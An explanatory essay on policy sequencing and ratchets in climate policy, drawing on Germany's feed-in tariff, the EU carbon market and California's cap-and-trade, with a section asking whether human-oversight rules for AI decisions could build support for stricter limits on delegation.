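# Policy sequencing and ratchets: what climate policy can teach the governance of AI decisions

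## Policy sequencing and the question it raises for AI

Policy sequencing is the ordering of policies so that the effects of an early one make a stricter later one possible. The idea comes mainly from the study of climate policy. Many economists favour a carbon price, meaning a tax on emissions or a cap on them with tradable permits, but governments have repeatedly struggled to enact one high enough to make much difference. Scholars of sequencing call anything that limits the stringency of the policies a government can adopt, meaning how much they demand, a barrier. Barriers can include cost, organised opposition, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without sharing the effort.

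When opponents can block a strict policy, most governments take whatever weaker policy can pass. Advocates of sequencing choose the weaker policy that would help the strict one pass later. Suppose that a subsidy for solar panels and a voluntary pledge by power companies would cut emissions by the same amount in their first year. The subsidy would also give installers, manufacturers and homeowners something to lose, which the pledge mostly would not. A Yale scholar wrote for EconoFact (2021) that the steps policymakers can take are often smaller than they would like, so they also need to ask what politics each step will create. Meckling and colleagues have applied this reasoning to Germany's renewable energy law, Pahle and colleagues to California's climate laws, and Bernstein and Hoffmann to local climate experiments.

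### How a policy changes later politics

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect of a policy on later politics. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, proposed that it works in two ways. A policy provides resources and incentives, which change what people can do politically and what they have reason to do. It also provides information and cues, which change how people interpret events. He complained that most research on the subject at the time was anecdotal.

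Residents' parking is an everyday example. A town council reserves the kerb on a few streets for residents with permits. Within a year the permit holders have grown used to parking outside their homes and will turn up at a council meeting to keep the scheme. People on the next street, where commuters now park, start asking for permits too. This is positive feedback, in which a policy builds support for itself. The permit holders have become a constituency, a group with an interest in keeping or extending a policy and the means to press for it. The same scheme can produce negative feedback in the same year if local shopkeepers, who have lost passing trade, form an association and back a candidate who promises to scrap it.

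Most early research on policy feedback looked at programmes that hand out benefits. In *When and how new policy creates new politics*, Jacobs and Mettler (2018) studied public opinion on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance reform, and expected burdens such as taxes and restrictions on behaviour to produce feedback too. A rule that requires a company to put a person in charge of a decision is a burden on the company.

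### Three questions to ask of a first step

The fullest attempt to turn feedback into advice for policymakers comes from Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*. Planners had used the term "wicked problem" since 1973 for problems without a clear solution or stopping point. A "super wicked" problem, of which climate change is the authors' main example, has four further features:

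- Time is running out, so a coalition that loses cannot simply regroup and try again a decade later, as supporters of US health reform did after 1993.
- Those who want to solve the problem also cause it, since even a committed environmentalist heats a home and travels.
- No central authority controls all the choices that a solution requires.
- Governments discount the future irrationally, much as a smoker who knows the risks still reaches for the next cigarette.

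For such a problem, Levin and colleagues recommend a series of small steps that accumulate in one direction, which they call progressive incrementalism. They think a single drastic law usually fails to win enough support, or passes and then causes such a shock that compliance suffers. They are equally critical of modest policies that are feasible but achieve little. They distinguish progressive incrementalism from small adjustments that drift back and forth, and from large reforms that look transformative but are repealed by the next government.

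Levin and colleagues suggest three questions for finding steps that accumulate. What would make the policy immediately hard to reverse? What would entrench support for it over time? What would expand the population that supports it? They class the first property, which they call immediate stickiness, as useful because it gives support time to grow, but a policy can do without it if support begins to grow soon enough. They class entrenchment and expansion as prerequisites, since a law that cannot be repealed but never gains support will not lead to a stricter one.

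The literature on path dependence, the study of how early choices narrow later ones, supplied them with four processes that could answer these questions.

| Process | What happens | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Reversal is costly or procedurally difficult from the start | What makes the policy hard to reverse at once? |
| Self-reinforcing | The cost of reversal rises as people invest in the policy and learn to work with it | What entrenches support? |
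| Increasing returns | The benefits grow over time, and outsiders who notice them want to join | What entrenches support, and what expands it? |
| Positive feedback | Newcomers join, and by joining they strengthen the position of the first beneficiaries | What entrenches support, and what expands it? |

Levin and colleagues use "lock-in" for durability that exists from the first day, whereas other writers use it for any situation that is hard to reverse, desirable or not. The group's "positive feedback" is also narrower than positive policy feedback in general, because it requires new people to join.

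American health insurance shows all four. In the 1930s the authorities granted tax-exempt status to prepaid hospital plans, the forerunners of the insurer Blue Cross. Lock-in followed quickly, since withdrawing the exemption would have taken a popular benefit away from people. Employers, hospitals and doctors then learned to operate a complicated private system, and each year of learning made switching to another system more expensive. Colleges trained staff for the insurers, which lowered their costs, and employees who had cover came to value it more. Workers without cover saw what their neighbours had and asked for the same, and as they joined, they strengthened the coalition behind private insurance. Membership of Blue Cross plans went from 600,000 in 1937 to around 6 million by 1940 and more than 15 million in 1945.

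Nobody designed this sequence, and at every stage it made universal public insurance harder to achieve. It is good evidence that small policies can set off large political changes, but not that a government can choose the direction in advance. Levin and colleagues concede that most path-dependent processes happen by accident, and that they are as likely to worsen a super wicked problem as to solve it. Cashore has since suggested that Canadian provinces might issue more licences to hunt moose, because moose browsing reduces the carbon that forests store and because the tourism businesses that grew up around hunting would make the policy hard to reverse. In *Integrating policy and ecology systems to achieve path dependent climate solutions* (2021), a plain-language account of that work from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, he also admits that if the policy turns out to be harmful,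 the same businesses will defend it.

Entrenchment can also hinder expansion. The first beneficiaries may fear that newcomers will dilute their benefits, and Levin and colleagues wonder whether some older Americans with public health cover resisted universal care for that reason. Worse, some benefits exist only while other people go without them. In the parking example, a permit holder who likes finding spaces on the next street does not want permits introduced there.

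### Two meanings of "ratchet"

Writers on climate policy use "ratchet" in two senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The first is a schedule of increases written into the rule. British Columbia's carbon tax, enacted in July 2008, began at 10 dollars a tonne and was to rise by 5 dollars each year. Each increase would take effect without a new vote unless a later legislature stopped the schedule.

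The second is a political process in which each step makes the next one possible. Levin and colleagues illustrate it with voluntary registries in which companies record their greenhouse gas emissions. Environmental groups back the registries as a first step towards compulsory reporting, while companies join because they want credit for early action if regulation comes. Once it comes, the regulated companies have a reason to want their competitors regulated too, so they support extending it. Levin and colleagues present this only as a plausible chain of events.

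A scheduled ratchet needs enough political support at the start to pass the strict stages along with the mild ones, and opponents then know the date of every increase. A political ratchet needs only enough support for the first step, but it does not guarantee a second. In the vocabulary of policy sequencing, "ratcheting up" is the political kind, in which a policy becomes stricter at a later stage because an earlier stage removed an obstacle. "Ratcheting out" means extending a policy to more sectors, issues or jurisdictions because of what an earlier stage achieved.

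### Delegation and the four levels of oversight

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision that a person would otherwise make. Many laws restrict it through human-oversight requirements, which require a person to make the decision, approve it, or be able to review it when an automated system is involved. Policy sequencing raises the question of whether such rules create constituencies that later support stronger limits on delegation.

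Answering the question requires a way to tell weaker rules from stronger ones. Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a car loan, and the bank's AI system rates her application poorly. The law might protect her at any of four levels.

1. Notice to the person affected. The system refuses the loan, and the bank must tell her that an automated system was involved. She has no right to anything further.
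2. Human review on request. The system refuses the loan, and the refusal stands unless she objects. If she does, a loan officer must look at the file again and must have the power to change the result.
3. Human approval before the decision takes effect. The system can only propose a refusal. The bank may not send the letter until a loan officer has approved it, whether or not she has asked for anyone to look.
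4. The decision reserved to a human. A loan officer weighs the application and decides. Software may collect the payslips, but the judgement is the officer's from the start.

Moving a rule from the second level to the third makes it stricter. Extending a second-level rule from loans to job applications covers more decisions without making the rule any stricter for the bank.

The scale measures what a law requires, which can differ greatly from what the applicant gets. An officer who has to review several hundred proposed refusals in a shift will approve them without reading them. This is nominal oversight, in which a person signs off as the rule requires but does not really scrutinize the decision. It can make a third-level rule worth no more to the applicant than a notice. It could also mislead the public into thinking somebody has dealt with the problem, or provoke a scandal that leads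 to a stricter law.

The rule has several possible constituencies. Applicants who have overturned a refusal might defend the right to review. Loan officers, doctors and others whose work the rule protects have a more direct interest, and usually a union or professional association. But the costs fall on a few companies that know exactly what they are paying, while the benefits are spread thinly over a public that seldom thinks about loan refusals. Levin and colleagues blame the same pattern for the weak coalitions behind carbon taxes. Their warning about first beneficiaries also applies here, because a profession that has protected its own decisions from automation may see no reason to campaign to protect anyone else's.

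### Why some researchers want limits on delegation

Some of the case for limits applies even if an AI system makes good loan decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on its taxpayers has a reason to listen to them. That dependence shrinks as AI systems take over more of the work and the decisions, even if nobody intends it to. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that does not, and states feel similar pressure from rival states. On this account, acts of delegation that can each make sense to whoever delegates could together cause a permanent loss of human influence over the institutions that people live under.

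Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but they expect such rules to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that do not. They say the rules may still be "important intermediary steps" towards something more robust, but they do not explain how one step would lead to the next. Sequencing is one possible answer, but their argument implies that it would be difficult. If AI systems keep improving, requiring human oversight will mean giving up more value every year, and support for the rule will have to grow at least as fast.

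Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind leave out the people who would fight back. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues trace only the feedback that makes the danger worse, and he expects mobilisation and countermobilisation to move events away from the path they describe. The criticism is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers will use the proceeds to influence policy and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether opponents of delegation can organise while governments and employers still depend on them.

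## Germany's renewable energy law

In 2000 Germany began to guarantee a fixed price to anyone who generated renewable electricity. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015) that subsidies like this one make carbon pricing politically possible. In 2021 Germany put a price on the carbon in petrol, diesel, heating oil and gas. The German record supports part of the paper's argument and counts against another part.

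### Carrots before sticks

Meckling and colleagues recommend starting with green industrial policy, meaning subsidies, purchase guarantees and quotas that build up low-carbon industries. They argue that a subsidy for wind power goes to a fairly small number of manufacturers, installers and investors, who each gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile. These recipients form trade associations and defend the subsidy. They also profit from anything that makes coal and gas more expensive, so as they grow, a carbon price gains supporters with money and political contacts.

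Subsidies can also win over older companies. Legal Planet's *Carrots are more durable than sticks* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, quotes a claim by Meckling and colleagues that subsidies encourage existing interest groups to rethink their attitude to decarbonisation. A utility that has bought wind farms has less to fear from a carbon price than one that owns only coal plants. The group uses the phrase "Carrots buy sticks" to describe how subsidies build support for later measures such as carbon pricing.

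Starting with a carbon price distributes costs and benefits the other way round. In a passage that Grist reprinted, Meckling and colleagues write that the costs fall on "the powerful few" and the benefits go to "the weak many". If a coal-fired power station emitted 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a price of €30 a tonne would cost its owner €300 million a year, enough to justify a great deal of lobbying. The benefit, slightly less warming, would be spread across everyone on earth, including people not yet born, and nobody would gain enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Meckling and colleagues add that even when a carbon price passes, polluters have usually won so many concessions that it has little effect.

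Opponents of renewable energy can anticipate this and try to stop it at the subsidy stage. The law professor Dan Farber suggests in Legal Planet's *Building Climate Coalitions* (2015) that such opposition sometimes backfires. American opponents made sure that federal subsidies needed frequent renewal, and renewable energy firms responded by building permanent lobbying networks. Farber finds Meckling and colleagues' overall argument very plausible, but he only hopes that the effect is as strong as they believe.

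Their main evidence was that about two-thirds of the 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had introduced some form of carbon pricing by 2013 had previously adopted a feed-in tariff (a guaranteed price for renewable electricity), a quota for renewable electricity, or both, as E&E News reported. Kelsey contrasted these places with Australia and the US federal government, where plans for emissions trading had failed without strong renewable energy policies to support them. But Australia had required electricity retailers to buy renewable power since 2001, so the contrast depends heavily on which policies count as strong.

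### How the feed-in tariff worked

The Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG) of 2000 obliged grid operators to connect any renewable energy plant and buy all its electricity at a fixed price for twenty years. Electricity consumers covered the gap between that price and the market price. The law set no limit on how many plants could qualify.

The guarantee removed most of the risk. A farmer who wanted solar panels on a barn could work out the income for the next two decades and take the figures to a bank. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) puts the support solar power needed in 2000 at around €500 per megawatt-hour (MWh). At that price, panels producing 4 MWh a year would have earned their owner €2,000 a year.

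Germany's large utilities did not want to change their business and opposed support for renewables. Pahle and colleagues explain that the law's designers therefore directed its benefits to newcomers, mainly equipment manufacturers and investors from outside the traditional power industry. This closely resembles the first half of Meckling and colleagues' argument. The newcomers became a constituency that still defended the law in 2017.

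The designers also expected solar power to become cheaper as manufacturers gained experience, and they wrote that aim into the legislation. By 2017 large solar plants needed only about €70 per MWh, a fall of 86%. (Pahle and colleagues print "7 €/MWh", which must be a slip. The German regulator publishes its auction results in cents per kilowatt-hour, and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour is €70 per MWh. They also describe the cost of renewables as close to that of fossil fuels, which would make no sense at €7.)

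Germany raised its renewable electricity targets as costs fell. In the early 2000s it aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewables by 2020. Later in the decade it raised that figure to 30%, and the laws of the *Energiewende*, or energy transition, added a target of at least 80% by 2050. Pahle and colleagues think cheaper technology was very likely essential to this ratcheting up, although they acknowledge that global markets had come to drive most of the fall in costs.

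As the technology got cheaper, Germany's wind manufacturers became some of the largest in the world, but its solar manufacturers declined steeply. A policy can therefore lower the cost barrier while losing part of the constituency it created.

### Who paid for it

At first the tariff cost consumers very little. Then investors built many solar plants while solar power was still expensive, and consumers had to pay for each plant for twenty years. The surcharge on electricity rose from €35.9 per MWh in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013.

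A household that used 3.5 MWh a year would have paid about €126 in surcharge in 2012 and €184 in 2013. The 2013 amount is around €15 a month, which is too little to make most people join a campaign. But the surcharge had risen by almost half in a single year for nearly every household, and public criticism was substantial. A cost too small to make people organise can still become a political issue if it rises quickly and visibly.

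Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, list excess rent capture, where recipients keep more money than they need to do what the subsidy is for, among the dangers of starting with subsidies. A guaranteed price makes this likely when technology is improving quickly, because the cost of a new solar plant can fall faster than the government lowers that price. Investors see the extra profit and hurry to build. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner also warn of lock-in, because recipients will resist any attempt to cut the subsidy.

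Germany reformed the tariff anyway. Under a 2014 law, operators of new plants sell their own electricity and receive a premium that shrinks when the market price rises. Since 2017, auctions have set the level of support, so contracts go to the developers who ask for the least. Pahle and colleagues judge that the reforms were very likely essential for renewables to keep growing.

Other European governments handled the same problem much worse. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) describes how subsidy costs soared around the time of the financial crisis, first in Spain and then in the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria. Although the schemes had a constituency, governments cut support sharply or suspended it, and some changed the terms for plants that were already running. The renewables industry lost many jobs.

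Germany also used exemptions to placate the opponents who could have done the most damage. Energy-intensive companies complained that the surcharge would make them uncompetitive. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were fully or partly exempt. Pahle and colleagues report a widespread view that the exemptions kept the law running at a high level of ambition. The Czech experience is consistent with this view. Heavy industry there had no exemption, and Leipprand and colleagues report that it lobbied hard against the policy.

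Other consumers had to make up the difference. If the exempt companies had paid nothing, everyone else would have paid about a third more than under an equal split. The actual increase was smaller because many exemptions were only partial, but households and smaller businesses still paid more so that heavy industry would not oppose the law.

### Carbon pricing arrives in stages

Germany has had a carbon price for power stations and heavy industry since 2005, when the EU Emissions Trading System began. The system caps total emissions and requires companies to hold a tradable permit for every tonne they emit. Simplified accounts of German policy, in which a carbon price followed subsidies by two decades, omit this system.

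| Year | Support for renewable electricity | Carbon pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Germany introduces the feed-in tariff | |
| 2003 | | The EU adopts emissions trading, to begin in 2005 |
| 2009 | | The EU agrees on a single cap from 2013, with an annual reduction factor of 1.74% |
| 2014 | Germany reforms the tariff and prepares for auctions | |
| 2018 | | The EU raises the factor to 2.2% from 2021 |
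| 2021 | | Germany begins to price heating and transport fuels |
| 2022 | Germany cuts the surcharge to zero | |
| 2023 | Germany abolishes the surcharge | The EU raises the factor to 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028 |

The reduction factor is a percentage of a fixed baseline, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year until the EU changes the factor. The EU has raised it from 1.74% to 2.2% and then to the current 4.3%, which cuts the time a cap starting at the baseline would take to reach zero from about 57 years to 45 and then 23.

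Germany's carbon price, introduced in 2021, covers fuels outside the EU emissions trading system. Suppliers pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide their fuel will release, and they pass the cost on to drivers and households. The price began at €25 a tonne and reached €55 in 2025. For 2026, the law provides for auctions at between €55 and €65. This scheduled ratchet was only fairly reliable. The government skipped the 2023 increase because energy was already so expensive, then returned to the original schedule in 2024.

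The renewables industry was not the only source of pressure for this carbon price. Ministers agreed on it in September 2019, on the day of one of the largest climate protests Germany had seen. They used some of the revenue to lower the renewables surcharge, and the federal government took over the remaining cost in 2022. The feed-in tariff may therefore have helped the carbon price in a way that had little to do with a green coalition, by leaving consumers with an unpopular charge that the government could offer to reduce with the new revenue.

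### Does the order show cause and effect?

Pahle and colleagues set a demanding standard for claims about sequencing. Such a claim must identify a barrier, explain exactly how an earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. Germany's renewable energy targets come reasonably close to meeting this standard. Solar power was too expensive, the tariff helped make it cheaper, and the targets went up. It is much harder to show that the subsidies led to carbon pricing.

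The count of 54 jurisdictions covers only places that ended up with a carbon price. To judge whether subsidies helped, one would also need to know how many places adopted them but never priced carbon. If two-thirds of the places without a carbon price also had feed-in tariffs or quotas, the count would not be evidence that subsidies helped. Around 18 of the 54 introduced a carbon price without first adopting either policy. In *Renewable Energy for Climate Policy?*, a doctoral dissertation from Aarhus University published ten years after the article, Møller (2025) still called the theory "largely untested" and presented his own results as a challenge to it.

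*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on the order of policies. It examines the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and finds a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), describes the method, which sorts climate policies into eight types, including regulation, subsidies, information campaigns and carbon pricing, and records when each country first used each type in each of six sectors.

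In 12 of the 15 countries with a national carbon price, the carbon price generally came after all seven other types of policy. Linsenmeier and colleagues compared countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year with countries that had not. On average, the adopters had used about 11 more of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector than the non-adopters. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result was less robust.

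These findings support Meckling and colleagues less strongly than they first appear to. Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all count as adopters in 2003 because of the same EU law, so these five countries, a third of the sample, are closer to one case than to five. Finland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Poland were among the first countries to price carbon, but they are missing from the sample because the data on their other policies were incomplete. Carbon pricing also came after research grants and information campaigns, which are unlikely to have created an industry that would lobby for carbon pricing.

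Even a perfectly consistent order would not prove that the earlier policies caused the later one. Students in an exam often answer the easy questions first and leave the hardest until last, even when answering the others doesn't help them with it. Governments have a similar reason to introduce subsidies before a carbon price, since subsidies provoke less opposition.

Some countries may also adopt more climate policies of every kind because they are keener on them or better able to carry them out. When Linsenmeier and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as wealth, education and corruption, the link between the number of earlier policies and carbon pricing weakened. They think such shared causes explain at least part of the link.

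Causation could also run backwards, because a government that already plans to price carbon may subsidise clean technology first to make the carbon price easier to bear. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim to have shown that the earlier policies caused the later ones. Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas, in *Which drives what?*, propose to study the direction of influence with Granger tests, which check whether changes in one thing help to predict later changes in another. Forward planning could mislead these tests too, because subsidies introduced to prepare for a carbon price could predict it without causing it.

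Leipprand and colleagues traced the EU's decisions through official documents, earlier research and interviews with 19 experts, many of them German. They found that renewable energy associations, environmental groups and Green parties did not support emissions trading at first. These groups expected it to do little for the climate and feared that governments would use it as a reason to end subsidies. This is evidence against Meckling and colleagues' account of coalitions, under which the renewables industry should have been among the early supporters.

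Their fear was reasonable. Under a fixed emissions cap, a new German wind farm reduces the need for permits at home, but a coal plant elsewhere can buy the spare permits and emit what the wind farm saved. Opponents of renewable energy subsidies used this argument to call the subsidies pointless. Around 2014, Britain and several other countries offered to support a strong emissions target if the EU dropped its renewables target. Seven of the people Leipprand and colleagues interviewed described a strong rivalry between supporters of the two policies.

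The interviews point to other reasons the EU was able to tighten its cap. Heavy industry received free permits and lobbied for more instead of attacking the whole system. Early permit prices were so low that warnings of economic ruin lost credibility. Officials who had struggled with 27 separate national plans were glad to hand the job to Brussels. Renewable energy subsidies did contribute, by lowering the cost of cutting emissions and giving power companies a new line of business. Many of those companies now support a strict carbon price, which fits the prediction that older interest groups can change sides.

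Leipprand and colleagues conclude that their results "do not fully support" the idea that green industrial policy paves the way for carbon pricing. They give more credit to falling costs and to what policymakers learned from their mistakes than to a coalition of green businesses. The renewables industry did not begin to campaign for high carbon prices, which reduce the subsidies it needs, until about fifteen years after the EU created its carbon market.

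## California's climate laws

In 2002 California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2006 it became the first US state to require broad cuts in emissions. It has since raised several of its targets and twice extended its carbon market. The framework in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) draws its examples from California and Germany. Their 2017 working paper gives a longer version of the argument.

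### Four barriers

Pahle and colleagues sort the obstacles to stricter climate policy into four groups. Cost matters more as targets get tougher, because the cheap ways to cut emissions run out and a coalition that accepted a small bill may not accept a large one. Distribution becomes a barrier when the people who lose from a policy are better organised than those who gain. Institutions are a barrier when agencies lack expertise or too many bodies can veto a policy. The EU, for example, needs every member state's consent to raise taxes, a decisive reason it chose emissions trading over a carbon tax. Free riding is a barrier because a state that acts alone bears the whole cost of a benefit it shares with the world, and it may also lose factories to places with weaker rules.

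| Barrier | Options for relaxing it |
|---|---|
| Cost | Subsidise new technology until it is cheap, then end the subsidy; add market incentives to rigid rules; extend a policy to more sectors |
| Distribution | Exempt or compensate powerful opponents; go easier on the sectors that resist most; concentrate benefits on groups that will defend the policy; offset the burden on poorer households |
| Institutions | Give the work to an experienced agency; write regulations into statute; start with policies that fewer bodies can veto; hold public hearings |
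| Free riding | Negotiate international agreements; link carbon markets; pay reluctant jurisdictions to join; spread clean technology and standards through trade |

Once an early policy has lowered a barrier, the government can make policy stricter (ratchet up) or broader (ratchet out). Either can happen without anyone having planned it.

### The lowest ceiling

Pahle and colleagues draw the barriers as ceilings of different heights, and a government can make policy only as strict as the lowest one allows. This reference renders their diagram as a formula:

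S = min(C, D, I, F)

S is the strictest policy the government can adopt, and C, D, I and F are the ceilings for cost, distribution, institutions and free riding.

An invented country has stringency ceilings of 40 for cost, 25 for distribution, 60 for institutions and 50 for free riding. It can reach a stringency of only 25 because organised opponents will block anything stricter. The government then subsidises wind power, and lobbying by the new industry raises the distribution ceiling to 55. Attainable stringency rises to 40, where cost becomes the limit. But if the subsidy is so expensive that voters turn against further spending and the cost ceiling drops to 20, attainable stringency falls to 20 as well. That is lower than before the subsidy, even though the opposition is much weaker.

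Useful work can also have no immediate effect. Training more regulators might raise the institutional ceiling from 60 to 80, but the country would stay at 25. Pahle and colleagues count progress on any one barrier as success so long as the others get no worse. By that standard the training succeeds, though it will have an effect only if the country first relaxes the other three barriers.

Nobody has measured real ceilings, and an obstacle can often fit more than one category. A steelmaker's complaint that foreign competitors pay no carbon price, for example, is about both distribution and free riding.

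Pahle and colleagues set three conditions for a valid sequencing claim: a barrier existed, the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that all three are very hard to establish rigorously. Germany's renewable energy targets came close to meeting these conditions, which apply to California too.

### From smog to greenhouse gases

California has regulated air quality since the 1960s. By the time its politicians turned to climate change, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had an expert staff and a long, sometimes contentious relationship with the legislature. The 2002 vehicle law gave CARB the job of limiting greenhouse gases from new cars, and CARB used the same kind of standards it had already used to reduce smog.

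Because of its early smog rules, California can also apply for federal permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the rest of the country, and other states may then copy them. Congress reserved this privilege for states that had adopted their own standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. The 2002 law therefore meets the first two conditions well. It is a case of ratcheting out, because it extended existing regulation to a new problem. The law also depends on federal consent. In 2025 President Trump signed a measure that blocked California's ban on sales of new petrol cars from 2035, as the Associated Press reported in *California air regulators update a key climate program* (2026).

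The 2006 act ordered the state to bring its emissions back to 1990 levels by 2020. CARB later added a cap-and-trade market as a backstop in case its other policies fell short. The market covered many sectors, as a state advisory team had recommended. Pahle and colleagues class the act and the market as "probably" ratcheting out, because they widened climate policy from cars to most of the economy. California had not suffered a surge in costs like the one that forced Germany to reform its feed-in tariff. Pahle and colleagues do not identify an obstacle that the vehicle law had removed, so this step does not clearly meet the second condition.

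### The 2010 ballot challenge

In 2010 two Texas oil companies, Valero and Tesoro, provided most of the money for Proposition 23, a ballot measure to suspend the 2006 act until California's unemployment rate had stayed at or below 5.5% for a full year. The rate was then about 12%, and the state had met that condition only three times since 1976, so suspension would have amounted to repeal. Voters rejected the measure by 61.6% to 38.4%, in a year when conservative Republicans won elections across the country.

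Biber (2013), in *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape*, credits decades of energy policy for the result. Laws on efficiency and renewable energy had created companies that would lose from repeal, while older companies had adjusted to regulation or even profited from it. Biber argues that this is partly why no major business interest within the state would support the proposition. Opponents raised about $31 million, compared with $10.5 million for supporters, the reverse of what one would expect when a policy's costs fall on a few companies and its benefits go to everyone.

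Green businesses were only part of this coalition. About 60% of the opponents' money came from individuals. Some were clean-technology investors, and others, such as Bill Gates, had no direct connection to the industry. Donors with clear links to clean technology gave at least 30% of the total, or about $9 million, and most of it arrived in late September and October. Opponents already led by 48% to 36% in one early-summer poll, although another poll in September showed the race almost even. *Prop. 23 battle marks new era in environmental politics* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) also describes campaigning by about twenty unions, by hospitals and health groups, and by the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger.

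The voting figures are also ambiguous. Counties that produced more renewable energy were no more likely to reject the proposition, and party allegiance was the best predictor of the result. But the proposition also lost in Republican-leaning counties such as San Diego and Placer, and on the same day Californians voted down an $18 vehicle fee to fund state parks, so Democratic loyalty and environmentalism do not fully explain the outcome. Biber's explanation is plausible, but he co-wrote the sequencing framework, so his article is not an independent test of it.

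The vote kept an existing law in place. This is entrenchment, the process by which a policy becomes harder to reverse. It would count as sequencing only if a stricter law followed. In 2016 the legislature set a stricter target, to cut emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. Pahle and colleagues say that figures on jobs in green industries helped win support for it.

The state had also made concessions to environmental justice groups, which campaign for neighbourhoods with heavy pollution. These groups had opposed cap-and-trade because a refinery could buy permits and keep polluting the area around it. The legislature reserved 25% of auction revenue for disadvantaged communities, and in 2016 it passed a companion law directing agencies to address local pollution. The groups' opposition was a barrier, and a stricter policy followed, but Pahle and colleagues only conjecture that the concessions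 made the programme easier to tighten.

### Renewable electricity targets

The renewable electricity targets provide stronger evidence. A 2002 law required utilities to work towards getting 20% of their electricity from renewable sources. The state raised the target to 33% by 2020, then in 2015 to 50% by 2030. In 2018 it raised the 2030 target to 60% and added the goal of a fully renewable or zero-carbon supply by 2045.

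Pahle and colleagues argue that falling costs made these increases possible, and that California's quota helped lower costs by creating a market for wind and solar power. The median price of a large American solar plant fell almost 60% between 2007–09 and 2015, to $2.70 per watt of capacity. Wind projects became about 27% cheaper after a peak in 2009–10.

Cheaper technology explains the 2015 increase to 50% better than the earlier increase to 33%. California adopted the 33% target in the late 2000s and wrote it into law in 2011, before most of the fall in costs. The global market also drove much of that fall, as it did for Germany. The increase to 50% comes closest to meeting all three conditions, provided the claim is only that Californian policy helped to lower costs.

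### The carbon market since 2025

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that extended cap-and-trade from 2030 to the end of 2045 and renamed it "cap-and-invest". The bills also directed CARB to align the cap with the state's emissions targets, according to ICAP's *California extends cap-and-trade to 2045*. CARB adopted new rules by ten votes to three in May 2026, and they took effect on 1 September.

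On paper, the rules are much stricter. Mondaq's *California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul* puts the allowances for 2027 to 2045 at 2.1 billion, down from 3.1 billion, with each allowance permitting one tonne of emissions. But CARB also created a pool of about 118 million extra allowances outside the cap for manufacturers and refiners that invest in cutting their emissions. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California extends its key climate program, but critics say it's being weakened* (2026), an analyst at the Environmental Defense Fund pointed out that CARB had to remove exactly this number from the cap to meet the 2030 target. If companies received the whole pool by 2030, the total supply for this decade would be no smaller than under the old rules. Through 2045, the pool would return only about 12% of the allowances CARB removed.

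CARB was under pressure over both cost and distribution. Two refineries had recently announced that they would close, and the industry warned that a tighter cap would drive others out and raise fuel prices. Pahle and colleagues count utilities among the groups that earlier policies had won over, but in 2026 Southern California Edison and Pacific Gas & Electric supported the final plan, a compromise that environmental groups opposed.

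Cap-and-trade had also created a constituency. Its auctions had raised $35 billion for climate projects, and transit operators, housing groups and city governments had come to rely on the money. Streetsblog San Francisco's *California Just Pulled the Rug Out From Under Transit* (2026) describes them as an "unusual coalition" against the new rules. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office projected that a fund that had been receiving around $4 billion a year would lose about $2 billion. Under the 2025 laws, high-speed rail gets $1 billion a year and the legislature's priorities another $1 billion, so that loss could leave local transit and housing with nothing. CARB denies that the new incentives will reduce auction revenue.

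The coalition lost the vote, but legislators then won back $450 million for climate projects (Yu 2026, *California Democrats claw back $450 million for climate projects*). That money protected some of the programmes but did not tighten the cap. A group that depends on a policy's revenue will fight for that revenue, and a government can satisfy the group without making the policy stricter. The targets already in statute, which CARB had to meet, probably did more to tighten the cap.

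The market has spread to other jurisdictions. California linked its market with Québec's in 2014, and in June 2026 the two signed an agreement with Washington state, which had designed its programme to be compatible. This is a fairly clear case of ratcheting out, because the existing market gave Washington a model and a larger group of trading partners. Such links can also break. Ontario joined in January 2018 but abolished its programme later that year, after a change of government.

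### The risk of bad lock-in

Economists and political scientists disagree about how much inefficiency a government should accept to win support. Most economists want a carbon price because it leads companies to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest. CARB estimates that its carbon market is four to six times as cost-effective as traditional prescriptive rules. Economists worry that an expensive policy will be hard to tighten, and that subsidies will outlast their purpose because the recipients defend them. Pahle and colleagues call it "bad lock-in" when a second-best policy becomes entrenched and blocks a better one. In the invented example, bad lock-in corresponds to the drop in the cost ceiling from 40 to 20.

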